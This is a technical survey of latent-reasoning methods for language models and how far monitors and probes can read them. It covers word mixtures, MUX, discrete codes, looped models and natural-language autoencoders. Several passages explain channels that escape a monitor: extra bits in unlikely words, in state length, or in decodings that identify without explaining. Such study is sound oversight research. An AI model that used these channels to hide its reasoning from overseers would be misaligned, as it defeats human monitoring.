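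$$\sum_v c_v = 0, \qquad \sum_v c_v e_v = 0$$

This is impossible if every set of $2s$ embeddings is affinely independent, meaning that no embedding in the set lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. That takes at least $2s-1$ dimensions. The toy model has two dimensions and would need three for mixtures of two words. Mixtures of ten words need 19, far fewer than any real language model has, and embeddings placed at random would almost certainly meet the condition. Trained embeddings are not random, though, and if several words have nearly the same embedding, a tiny error in the vector can change which of them a reader recovers.

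Even a unique reading may contain more than its top word. If 1200 has a weight of 0.9, the remaining 0.1 could go to any one of the 50,256 other words in GPT-2's vocabulary. Each choice gives a different vector with the same top word, so the choice could carry more than 15 bits of information that a monitor recording only the top word would miss. The formula allows this, but it doesn't show that trained models do it.

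### Training models to take mixtures as input

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep information that soft thinking throws away. The hidden state holds context that the next-word probabilities don't show, but feeding it back directly, as Coconut does, gives the model an input unlike the embeddings it learned to process. Their method, Latent Thoughts Tuning, combines the two:

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\mathrm{pred}}$$

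Here $h$ is a hidden state, $e_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the soft-thinking mixture, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 0$ this is soft thinking, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is a raw hidden state. The fused vector lies closer to the hull $\mathcal{M}$ than the hidden state does:

$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{M}) \le \alpha\, \mathrm{dist}(h, \mathcal{M})$$

To see why, let $m$ be the point of the hull nearest to $h$. Because the hull is convex, it also contains $\alpha m + (1-\alpha)e_{\mathrm{pred}}$, which is at distance $\alpha \lVert h - m \rVert$ from $z$.

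Training has three stages. The model first learns to write out solutions. Liu and colleagues then insert raw hidden states as latents before the words to which the model gave a low probability. In the third stage, they replace the raw hidden states with fused vectors. The loss is ordinary next-word prediction on the text that remains, so no term rewards a latent for holding any particular content.

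The fused model averaged 36.4%, 52.4% and 68.8% at the three sizes, beating written reasoning at each. Coconut fell from 50.3% at 3B to 41.5% at 8B. Skipping the fusion stage lowered the score by 8.0 points at 3B and 23.5 points at 8B. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the 8B model's separate embedding tables for input and output, which make a raw hidden state a poorer substitute for a word.

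The bound on distance is a weak guarantee of readability, because the term $\alpha h$ can carry anything that a Coconut latent can, at a smaller scale, and the saved weights describe only the other term. In a plot of latents from twenty problems, the fused vectors stay apart while Coconut's converge after two steps. This is evidence against collapse, but vectors can differ without being readable.

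A stricter version appears in an appendix to *Selective Latent Thinking*, by Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026). In the paper's main method, a small network compresses short stretches of the solution into vectors that aren't tied to the vocabulary, and a gate decides which stretches to leave as text. On Llama 3.2 1B, this method shortened the written reasoning by 58% and lowered average accuracy from 56.9% to 54.1%. Accuracy depended heavily on leaving numbers as text. When random stretches were compressed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When only the words around the numbers were compressed, accuracy was 51.8%.

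In the appendix variant, Latent-SLT, a latent block has to be a mixture of exactly ten words. An encoder reads the written solution in segments of one to three tokens. At the end of each segment it produces a distribution $q$ over the vocabulary, and the block averages the embeddings of the ten most probable words:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{10} q_{(i)}\, e_{v_{(i)}}$$

A decoder receives the block in place of the segment and has to continue the solution. Xie and colleagues then discard the encoder and train the model to produce the same ten-word distributions $t$ by itself:

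$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}} + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{i=1}^{10} t_{p,i}\,\big(\log t_{p,i} - \log \hat p_{p,v_{p,i}}\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of latent positions and $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution. Finally, a gate learns whether to write the next token as text or to cover the next two or three with one block.

Xie and colleagues added the gate to two existing latent models. After reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own attempts), average accuracy on four arithmetic sets rose from 58.3% to 63.9% with Llama 3.2 1B, and the model used slightly fewer tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on harder mathematics and science questions rose from 41.7% to 43.4%, compared with 37.5% for written reasoning with reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on accuracy, just 17% of reasoning positions stayed latent, compared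 with 67% when the reward also penalized explicit text. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same in both cases (77.3% and 77.1%).

Of the trained methods, Latent-SLT comes closest to the mixture formula. Every block is a blend of ten real words, and an operator can save both the words and their weights. But the objective only requires the words to help the decoder continue, so they don't have to come from the segment that the block replaces. A block that replaces "400=" might consist of ten words unrelated to the sum. The choice of ten words from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 could in principle convey about 148 bits.

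### Leaving the vector free and fixing its readout

Other methods specify which words a latent should decode to but don't restrict the vector itself. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent a stretch of the reference trace and trains that latent's logit-lens reading to match the words in the stretch. The model then takes the hidden state directly as its next input, as in Coconut.

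The target has to be a single distribution over the vocabulary, yet the order of the words matters. MUX therefore gives earlier words more weight. For a stretch of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_S$, the target $m$ and the loss are

$$m_v = \frac{\sum_{j:\, r_j = v} w_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \quad w_j = 0.9^{\,j-1}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(m^{(k)} \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W z_k/\tau)\big)$$

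where $\tau$ is a temperature and $K$ counts the latents that have a stretch of their own. The total loss adds the answer loss and a distillation term like CODI's. If each number is one token, "3\*400=1200" gives 3 a weight of 0.244, the multiplication sign 0.220, 400 0.198, the equals sign 0.178 and 1200 0.160. Unlike the average embeddings that Chen and colleagues tested, this target preserves word order: 1200 has a weight of 0.244 in "1200/20=60" and 0.160 in "60/20=1200".

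Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that the target determines the whole stretch, given its length, exactly when no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. This always holds with a decay of 0.9. If two sets had equal totals, 0.9 would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only possible non-zero rational roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1. Rounding on a computer could still make two different totals equal, but not for the stretches of up to eleven tokens in their experiments.

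The proof covers only the step from words to weights. In the step from weights to vector, MUX avoids the ambiguity of the toy model because the readout computes one distribution from each vector. But the loss doesn't control how that distribution divides probability among words outside the stretch, since their target weight is zero and they contribute no term of their own to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. If a latent for "3\*400=1200" puts 1% of its probability on other words, the lowest possible loss is $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$, whether that 1% goes to 1600 or to any other word. A latent can therefore match its target almost perfectly and still carry extra information in its least likely words.

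MUX had the best accuracy of the latent methods in all 32 comparisons that Suleymanzade and colleagues ran. These are the scores on GSM8K after training on equation-style solutions:

| Model | CODI | SIM-CoT | MUX | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

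The vocabulary targets add less than 0.01% to training overhead, compared with 16–32% for SIM-CoT's decoder. Without the distillation term, they still reached 38.6% accuracy on GPT-2, about twice the 19.1% of a model that answers directly. Chen and colleagues found that a decoder loss without Coconut's curriculum did not improve GPT-2's results, so whether step targets need a curriculum may depend on the form of the target.

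To measure readability, Suleymanzade and colleagues took the top five logit-lens words of each latent on test problems. With MUX, these included 68.6% of the tokens in the matching stretch, compared with 12.5% for CODI. Some stretches contain more than five different tokens, which lowers MUX's score. The comparison puts CODI at a disadvantage because CODI isn't trained to put the second step in the second latent or to store operators. Shen and colleagues found the intermediate results in CODI's top five words far more often when they counted matches at any latent. MUX's training also uses the logit lens to read the latents, so the 68.6% shows that the training carries over to new problems, but not that an independent reader could recover the steps.

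The meaning of a set of words also depends on the task. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained MUX on a puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to reach the smallest total that isn't negative. Each latent's target gives equal weight to every partial sum reachable so far. MUX solved 99.6% of the puzzles, compared with 84.6% for written reasoning, and the top five words recovered 90.4% of the partial sums. In the arithmetic model, 3, 400 and 1200 in one latent are parts of a single equation, but in the puzzle model they would be three alternatives. A reader has to know how the model was trained to tell which is meant.

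Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A\*-Thought-V2*, apply a similar target to much larger models and longer solutions. They keep some steps as text and turn each of the others into one latent. To choose, they reduce the model's hidden states to three dimensions and measure the angle between each step's movement and the overall direction from question to solution. In the best-performing version, steps at more than 90° become latents. The target for a latent gives equal weight to each of the $l$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_l$ in its step:

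$$y_v = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[r_j = v], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{latent}} = -\sum_v y_v \log \hat p_v$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's predicted distribution at the latent. The full loss adds this, with a weight $\lambda$, to the usual loss on the text.

Xu and colleagues trained models on about 3,000 mathematics solutions and tested them on six benchmarks, including three years of the AIME (a competition for strong high-school students) and graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 91.5%, compared with 89.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 93.9%, compared with 92.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Responses were about 16% shorter for both models. Removing the word targets lowered the larger model's average on the three AIME sets from 94.5% to 72.5%.

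Accuracy at this scale is encouraging, but the latents have three weaknesses for anyone who wants to read them. First, equal weights discard word order, so "the first answer is right, the second wrong" has the same target as "the second answer is right, the first wrong". This matters more for sentences than for equations. In MUX, equal weights lower the GSM8K score by only three points, and Suleymanzade and colleagues suggest that the order of an equation is often easy to guess from its parts. Second, the inputs at latent positions differ between training and inference. In training, the input is the average embedding of the step, which is a true mixture of words. At inference, it is the model's last hidden state, which may not be such a mixture. Third, the steps at large angles are more often ones where the model checks, corrects or reconsiders its work. An overseer would particularly want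 to see these changes of mind in plain text, but this method tends to remove them.

### Latents from a fixed list of codes

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), which replaces continuous vectors with a list of 10,000 discrete codes. The model reasons by predicting these codes one at a time, as if they were words.

The codes come from pictures of text. Chang and colleagues render about a million written solutions as images and pass them through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images, which turns each picture into a short series of vectors. Each vector $h_i$, with a little random noise $\epsilon_i$ added, picks the nearest code vector in the list:

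$$a_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i + \epsilon_i - c_k \rVert_2$$

A decoder then has to write out the original solution from the codes alone. The encoder, code list and decoder train together. The loss combines the decoder's error with a term that pulls each $h_i$ and its code vector together, so the decoder's error shapes what the codes mean.

Training the reasoning model takes three stages. In the first, the language model stays frozen while small projection layers learn to map code vectors into its embedding space. In the second, the model learns to answer a question by producing the solution's codes and then the answer, with the ordinary next-word loss. The decoder continues to train alongside, behind a stop-gradient, so here it only follows the model. The third stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward

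$$r = R_{\mathrm{answer}} + 0.25\, R_{\mathrm{process}} + 0.1\, R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

For the process reward, the decoder turns the codes into text, and a frozen language model answers the question with that text as added input. The reward depends on whether that answer is correct, which encourages codes that decode to useful reasoning. But because the frozen model also receives the question, it may answer correctly even when the text is a poor explanation. Zhao and colleagues withheld the question from SELR's decoder to rule out this kind of shortcut.

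With Qwen3-4B, DLR scored 62.2% on GSM8K using six or seven codes per problem, while written reasoning scored 83.1% using about 120 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL scored 54.0% with DLR and 69.4% with written reasoning. The written-reasoning models had no reinforcement learning, so the true gaps may be wider. DLR's lead over other latent methods is hard to judge because Chang and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They list 13.3% for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, whereas Shen and colleagues reported 55.6%.

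Codes strictly limit how much content can be hidden. Each code is one choice among 10,000, so it carries at most 13.3 bits, with no weights or unlikely words to hold more. The average GSM8K problem uses 6.5 codes, or at most about 86 bits. But a code isn't a word, so a person has to rely on the decoder to know what it means.

Chang and colleagues show two decoded solutions from GSM8K. In the first problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text multiplies 3 by 60 and then 180 by 3 to get 540, the correct number, but gives the unit as miles instead of metres. In the second, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. The decoded text has the name Ethan instead of Eliza and includes the phrase "extra comic pays". It contains 40\*10 = 400 and 5\*12 = 60, but it doesn't show where the 12 comes from, and it ends at "400+60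 left" without giving the sum. The model still answers 460, which is correct.

Chang and colleagues call such errors trivial, and the arithmetic is mostly preserved. But the decoder doesn't see the question, and it appears to fill gaps with plausible details. A reader can't tell which details come from the codes. None of this shows whether DLR's answers depend on the codes at all.

### Latents that stand for a sentence

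*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) ties latents to whole sentences. It first trains GPT-2 as an encoder and decoder, so that one vector can represent one reasoning step. In one version, the decoder has to reconstruct the encoded step from its vector, and it restored 98.5% of steps exactly on GSM8K. In the other, the vector encodes the question and the steps so far, and the decoder has to write the next step.

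Hwang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and decoder and train a separate latent model to predict the vector of the next sentence, $\hat h_{t+1}$, from the question and the earlier vectors. The main loss is the frozen decoder's error on the correct sentence $s_{t+1}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(s_{t+1} \mid \hat h_{t+1}\big)$$

A second, contrastive term rewards predicted vectors that are closer to the true sentence's vector than to those of other sentences. Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, this decoder finishes training before the latent model's training begins, so the two cannot jointly learn a code.

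The trained model can run in two ways. It can feed each predicted vector straight back in, or it can decode the vector into a sentence, encode that sentence again and continue from the new vector. Decoding and re-encoding strips out anything in the vector that the sentence doesn't express, a stronger guarantee than any of the word mixtures offer. It costs surprisingly little accuracy. The table shows one version of the model on arithmetic, commonsense questions, logic puzzles and a block-stacking task:

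| Task | Written reasoning | Decoded and re-encoded | Vectors fed straight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.7% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 77.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Blocksworld | 84.3% | 76.3% | 80.8% |

Re-encoding also made the model more robust to random noise. When Hwang and colleagues added it to the vectors, accuracy fell faster in the version that fed them straight back, especially on arithmetic. But writing out every sentence takes extra computation, which cancels much of the saving that motivates latent reasoning.

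However, the decoded steps can be fluent without being well reasoned. GPT-4o rated them mostly above 3 out of 5 but below ordinary written reasoning, with the largest gap in soundness. On a commonsense question about why a hungry person would go fishing, the model correctly chose "catching fish" over options that included "have fun". But its decoded steps describe fishing first as a common activity for people who enjoy the outdoors, then as recreation that people take up for fun. The reason that best supports the answer, "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food", appeared only when Hwang and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate layers.

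## Can every pass of a looped model be kept readable?

The methods so far supervise latents that each have their own position in the text. A looped model instead revises one state over several passes, so its designers have to decide after which passes the output layer should predict well. They can put the loss on the last pass only, on every pass (as in Ouro), or on a pass picked at random (as in Huginn).

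### Where to put the loss

Write $\ell^{(t)}$ for the error in predicting the next word $x_{i+1}$ from the state after pass $t$:

$$\ell^{(t)} = -\log p^{(t)}(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

A loss on the last pass alone lets the earlier states take any form that leads to the right answer. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models this way to follow eight links through a graph and name the last node, then decoded every pass. Within a single model, the prediction advanced mainly one node per pass on some paths and mainly two on others. So even when each pass decodes to a sensible node, a reader can't assume that the third pass holds the third step.

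Zhu and colleagues supervise every pass of Ouro. After each pass, a small trained component called the exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of stopping for the first time at pass $t$ is therefore

$$p_\phi(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

with whatever remains going to the last pass, $T$. The loss for each word weights the errors by these probabilities:

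$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\phi(t)\, \ell^{(t)} \;-\; \beta H(p_\phi)$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the gate spreads its probability evenly. Without this term, the gate tends to assign more probability to later passes, which then get more training, improve and receive still more probability. If all the probability ended up on the last pass, the sum would reduce to $\ell^{(T)}$. Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term so that the model could learn how many passes each word needs, but the term also keeps the early passes supervised.

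For Huginn, Geiping and colleagues draw the number of passes $r$ at random during training, with a mean of about 32 and a long tail of higher values. They compute the loss only on the output after pass $r$. Averaged over many draws, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell^{(r)}\big] = \sum_r P(r)\, \ell^{(r)}$$

Huginn's sum looks like Ouro's, with fixed weights in place of the gate. But Huginn is trained to produce states that the coda can turn into a prediction, and the output layer may not be able to read those states directly. To save memory, training also sends the error signal back through only the last eight passes.

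### How often a pass names the next word

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared the results of these choices. They studied Ouro-2.6B (48 layers, run four times), Huginn with 16 passes, and Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. On eight prompts, they applied the logit lens at every layer and counted how often its top word was the one the model went on to emit:

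| Model | Partway through the computation | Where the training loss applies |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 15–25% at every depth | 63%, after the coda |
| Ouro | 1–7% inside a loop | 64–71%, at the end of each loop |
| Qwen | at most 9% in layers 8–40 | not reported |

The probabilities follow the same pattern. At the end of each loop, Ouro gives the emitted word an average probability of 0.61–0.65. Huginn gives it only 0.02–0.045 through most of the recurrence and 0.47 after the coda.

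Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn is weakly readable everywhere because training with random loop counts exposes states of every depth to the output layer. This explanation fits the formula above, but they tested only one model from each of the three families, and the models differ in size, data and architecture as well as in their losses. Ouro's readability is very local. Even one layer before the end of its last loop, the logit lens matches the model's final choice for only 71% of words.

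Between these points, Wang and Reid used a different reader, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in a state $h_v$ affects a later state $h_t$, averages this over 1,000 text samples, and passes the result to the output layer:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{reading} = \mathrm{softmax}(W J_v h_v)$$

In one example, Ouro must name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens shows words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the middle layers of the second loop it shows "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and it still shows "Italy" in the third and fourth loops. But because the lens measures influence on later states, it misses anything that the model stores but isn't currently using.

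Ouro doesn't seem to carry "Italy" directly from one loop to the next. When Wang and Reid used the averaged Jacobian to map a second-loop state to the third loop, the "Italy" component was only about a tenth as large as in the real third-loop state. They conclude that each loop converts its result into a form close to a word, and the next loop works out the rest again. In Huginn, which has no loss at fixed loop boundaries, an intermediate answer found by the second or third pass stays readable through all sixteen. But when Wang and Reid stopped feeding the embedded question back in at the eighth pass, the answer became unreadable within one pass. So when a concept is readable in every pass, the model may be recomputing it each time.

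### Why the next word is not the reasoning

Suppose a looped model has read the problem about John's books and has reached the colon in "The answer is:". Under a per-pass loss, the target at this position is 60 on every pass. The intermediate result, 1200, is never a target here, and giving it probability raises the error. If the second pass gives 60 a probability of 0.4 and 1200 a probability of 0.5, its error is $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. Moving the probability from 1200 to 60 lowers the error to $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. The model therefore does best if it computes 1200 in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up. That may be why Wang and Reid needed another reader to find "Italy".

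For most words, reading every pass adds little to reading the first. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded eight looped models after each pass. In six of them, including four versions of Ouro, the top choice after the first pass was already the final one for 76–89% of the words in the answers. Later changes in probability mostly reinforced that choice. Huginn settled more gradually, reaching 33% after the first pass and 90% only after eight to eleven of its sixteen passes. The top choice switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. However, these figures average over every word in an answer, and many words are easy to predict, so the few that depend on real calculation could behave differently.

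Zhu and colleagues make a stronger claim for Ouro. They say that because the loss applies directly to each pass, decoding a pass gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents". For evidence, they asked the model whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. The answer after the second pass matched the answer after the fourth for only 36.1% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the model is still reasoning and hasn't fixed its answer at the start.

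The result shows that later passes can change an answer, but not that the decoded answers reveal why. Agreement of 36.1% on a yes-or-no question is below the 50% expected from two coin flips, so the early passes may lean towards one label and the later ones towards the other. Zhu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also requires the answer to change when someone alters the intermediate state, and they did not test this. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which examines how looped models handle problems longer than those in training, pairs its logit-lens readings with such interventions.

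Huginn's extra passes may contain little step-by-step reasoning to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little sign of it on arithmetic with either the logit lens or the coda lens. Increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised Huginn's GSM8K accuracy only from 3.11% to 4.93%, while written reasoning raised it to at least 24.87%.

### Giving each loop its own step

If the passes are to show reasoning steps, the loss needs reasoning steps as targets. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary model with 24 layers, by turning its middle 12 layers into a loop. The model gets a scrambled table of rules: Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve, Eve to Kai, and so on. It then has to start at Ben and apply the rule three times. The output layer should give Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the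 third. With $s_t$ for the correct name after $t$ steps and $d$ for the number of steps, the loss is in essence

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{steps}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{d} \log p^{(t)}(s_t)$$

Shapiro calls this exact intermediate-state supervision. Unlike Ouro's loss, it uses a target that changes from loop to loop. In the example of John's books, the target would be 1200 after the first loop and 60 after the second.

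Shapiro then removed the intermediate labels and graded only final answers for the last 1,000 training steps. On new problems of one to four steps, 625 of 640 states still decoded to the correct name. Shapiro also ran the model for more loops than the problem needed. Of the 384 extra states, 357 gave the next name in the chain. Only one repeated the answer, which is what the extra states should have done if the model had merely learned to display a list of names and stop. This is good evidence that each loop applies the rule once. The result also held when Shapiro froze the original weights and trained only 6 million added parameters (636 of 640 states, and 380 of 384 extra loops).

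The training setup makes this persistence less surprising. If the last phase mixed problems of different lengths and graded each one after its own last step, one-step problems still trained the first loop, two-step problems the second, and so on. Answer-only training of this kind still favours one step per loop. The 1,000 training steps without labels were also a mild test, because nothing in that phase rewarded the model for abandoning the stepwise method.

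The mechanism works for somewhat more steps than it was trained on. Models trained on up to 8 steps stayed above Shapiro's threshold of 71% accuracy until about 11.6 steps, and a model trained on up to 12 steps did so until about 18. At 22 steps, accuracy fell to 10.9%. Because the model keeps applying the rule, it also has to stop after the right number of loops. Shapiro set that number by hand in the main experiments. A component trained to choose it from the problem was right in only 70 of 768 cases.

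The model transferred poorly to other wording without more training. When Shapiro rephrased the task as people handing a token to one another, or as a chain of contacts, accuracy was 17.4% and 20.3%. After training on such sentences, it reached 86.0% and 79.0%. The earlier training helped the model learn faster. With the small set of added parameters, a model that already had the stepwise mechanism scored 60.3% after 3,000 steps of verbal training, against 41.7% for one that started fresh. Its lead was just as large on the chain of contacts, which neither model had trained on.

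New training can also destroy the mechanism. When Shapiro tried to teach the small-parameter version to apply the rule in reverse, its accuracy on the original task fell to 9.4% at the worst depth within 100 steps, even though a quarter to a third of the training examples came from that task. A model that was readable when tested might therefore become unreadable after further fine-tuning.

Shapiro's models have no counterparts trained without intermediate labels. Wu and colleagues compared five pairs of graph-following models, identical except that one model in each pair had step targets, a loss on the correct node at every loop. When run past the eighth loop, the models with step targets advanced one more node, while the others stayed at the answer. Wu and colleagues then froze the models and fitted a linear map that adjusted the state before one extra loop. With this adjustment, the models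 with step targets could advance one node in 100% of cases but two nodes in only 13.2%. For models trained on the final answer alone, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. The step targets therefore changed what the loops could compute as well as what could be read from them.

Wu and colleagues saw a stronger version of this in Ouro, which they trained to delete pairs of antonyms from a list, one pair per step. They then fitted a linear map for problems with five to eight deletions, allowing only four loops. The model trained on final answers reached 98.0%, compared with 7.8% for the model trained to make one deletion per loop. A model that takes exactly one step per loop is easy to follow, but it runs out of loops on problems with more than four steps.

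Exact supervision also needs a known list of steps, each short enough for the output layer to produce as one word. Tasks based on a rule table fit these requirements. A step such as "3\*400=1200" would need something like SIM-CoT's decoder. Many real problems also have several correct solutions with different intermediate results.

### What a normalized output layer misses

Even with a loss on every pass, part of the state can escape control. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show this for the length of the vector. Before applying $W$, most models normalize the state by dividing it by its typical size. In the common version, RMSNorm (leaving out its learned weights),

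$$r(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2}$$

where $d$ is now the number of entries in $h$. If $c$ is any positive number, then $\mathrm{rms}(ch) = c\,\mathrm{rms}(h)$, so

$$r(ch) = \frac{ch}{c\,\mathrm{rms}(h)} = r(h)$$

The output layer therefore gives exactly the same probabilities for $h$ and $ch$. The error $\ell$ stays constant as $c$ varies, and its derivative with respect to $c$ must be zero. By the chain rule, at $c = 1$,

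$$0 = \frac{d}{dc}\,\ell(ch) = \nabla \ell(h) \cdot h$$

The gradient has no component along $h$, so the loss on a pass gives no direct signal to make that pass's state longer or shorter. (Real models add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes this approximate.)

The next pass does receive the length. In the models Sharma and Vu studied, each pass computes an update from the normalized state and adds it to the unnormalized state. Write $h = su$, where $s$ is the length and $u$ the direction, and let $b(u)$ be the update. The new state is $su + b(u)$. The part of $b(u)$ that points along $u$ makes the state longer, and the rest turns it. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 1,000 by less than 0.06 degrees. As the state grows, later passes therefore change its direction less, and the output layer uses only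 the direction. Losses on later passes depend on the earlier length through this effect, but that signal also fades as the state grows.

Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, using four passes and no normalization between them. The table gives the average length of the final state and, for the larger model, the perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better:

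| Loss | Output layer | Length, 44M | Length, 129M | Perplexity, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pass | normalized | 5,674 | 5,997 | 4.88 |
| Every pass | normalized | 39,207 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Every pass | not normalized | 44 | 77 | 4.92 |
| Every pass, with length penalty | normalized | 17 | 22 | 4.91 |

Adding a loss on every pass made the growth worse and made the extra passes nearly useless. In a separate test of the 129M model trained on every pass with normalized outputs, perplexity was 4.98 after one pass and 4.97 after four. With the length penalty, it improved from 4.67 to 4.53.

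The penalty is the simplest remedy. It adds the average squared size of the states to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{size}} = \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{rms}(h_k)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

where $K$ is the number of passes. Designers can also leave out normalization when they decode the intermediate passes, so that the loss depends on length, or normalize the state between passes, so that length never carries over. Ouro already does the last of these, which protects it from runaway growth. In a version of the small models with Ouro's exit-weighted loss but without that normalization, the states still grew to lengths in the thousands.

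A model could store information in the length of a state, where a logit lens with normalization would never show it. Sharma and Vu's models don't appear to do this. Resetting every state to the length it had after the first pass raised the prediction error of the models with normalized outputs by at most 0.0005. But Sharma and Vu leave open whether other properties of the state also escape the loss.

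## Can probes be trained together with the model they read?

The main argument for training probes and model together comes from the failures of the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The NLA is the most developed reader trained without changing the model. Training only a reader would be simpler than using decoders, word mixtures or per-loop losses, which all change the model.

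### Describing a frozen model in English

An NLA consists of the verbalizer built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and its partner, the reconstructor, which turns the verbalizer's text $z$ back into a vector $\hat h$. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training changes only these copies. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

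where $\bar h$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To keep it in ordinary English, both parts now first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. During the main training, a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style of those summaries. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

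Explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with replies in the original language. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its own states than from the text.

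But Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies a state, not whether the description is right. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever John's total was 1200 and "Wednesday" whenever it was 1600. The reconstructor could learn this and recover the right vector every time, although neither word has anything to do with the books. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar experiment. An NLA that started out making implausible claims reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%.

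### How much do the specific claims matter?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B one claim at a time. The audit changes a single specific claim $c$ to a false alternative, for instance one name to another, and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}), \qquad \tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

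Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited text, and $f$ is the average similarity between a reconstruction and the wrong state, so $\tilde r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the claim is *grounded*, which means that the reconstruction depends on it, whether or not the claim is true.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 and 4.2% at the most lenient threshold. These figures are lower bounds, because reconstruction is an insensitive test. In a control where the state was sure to contain a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would still be only about 7.5%.

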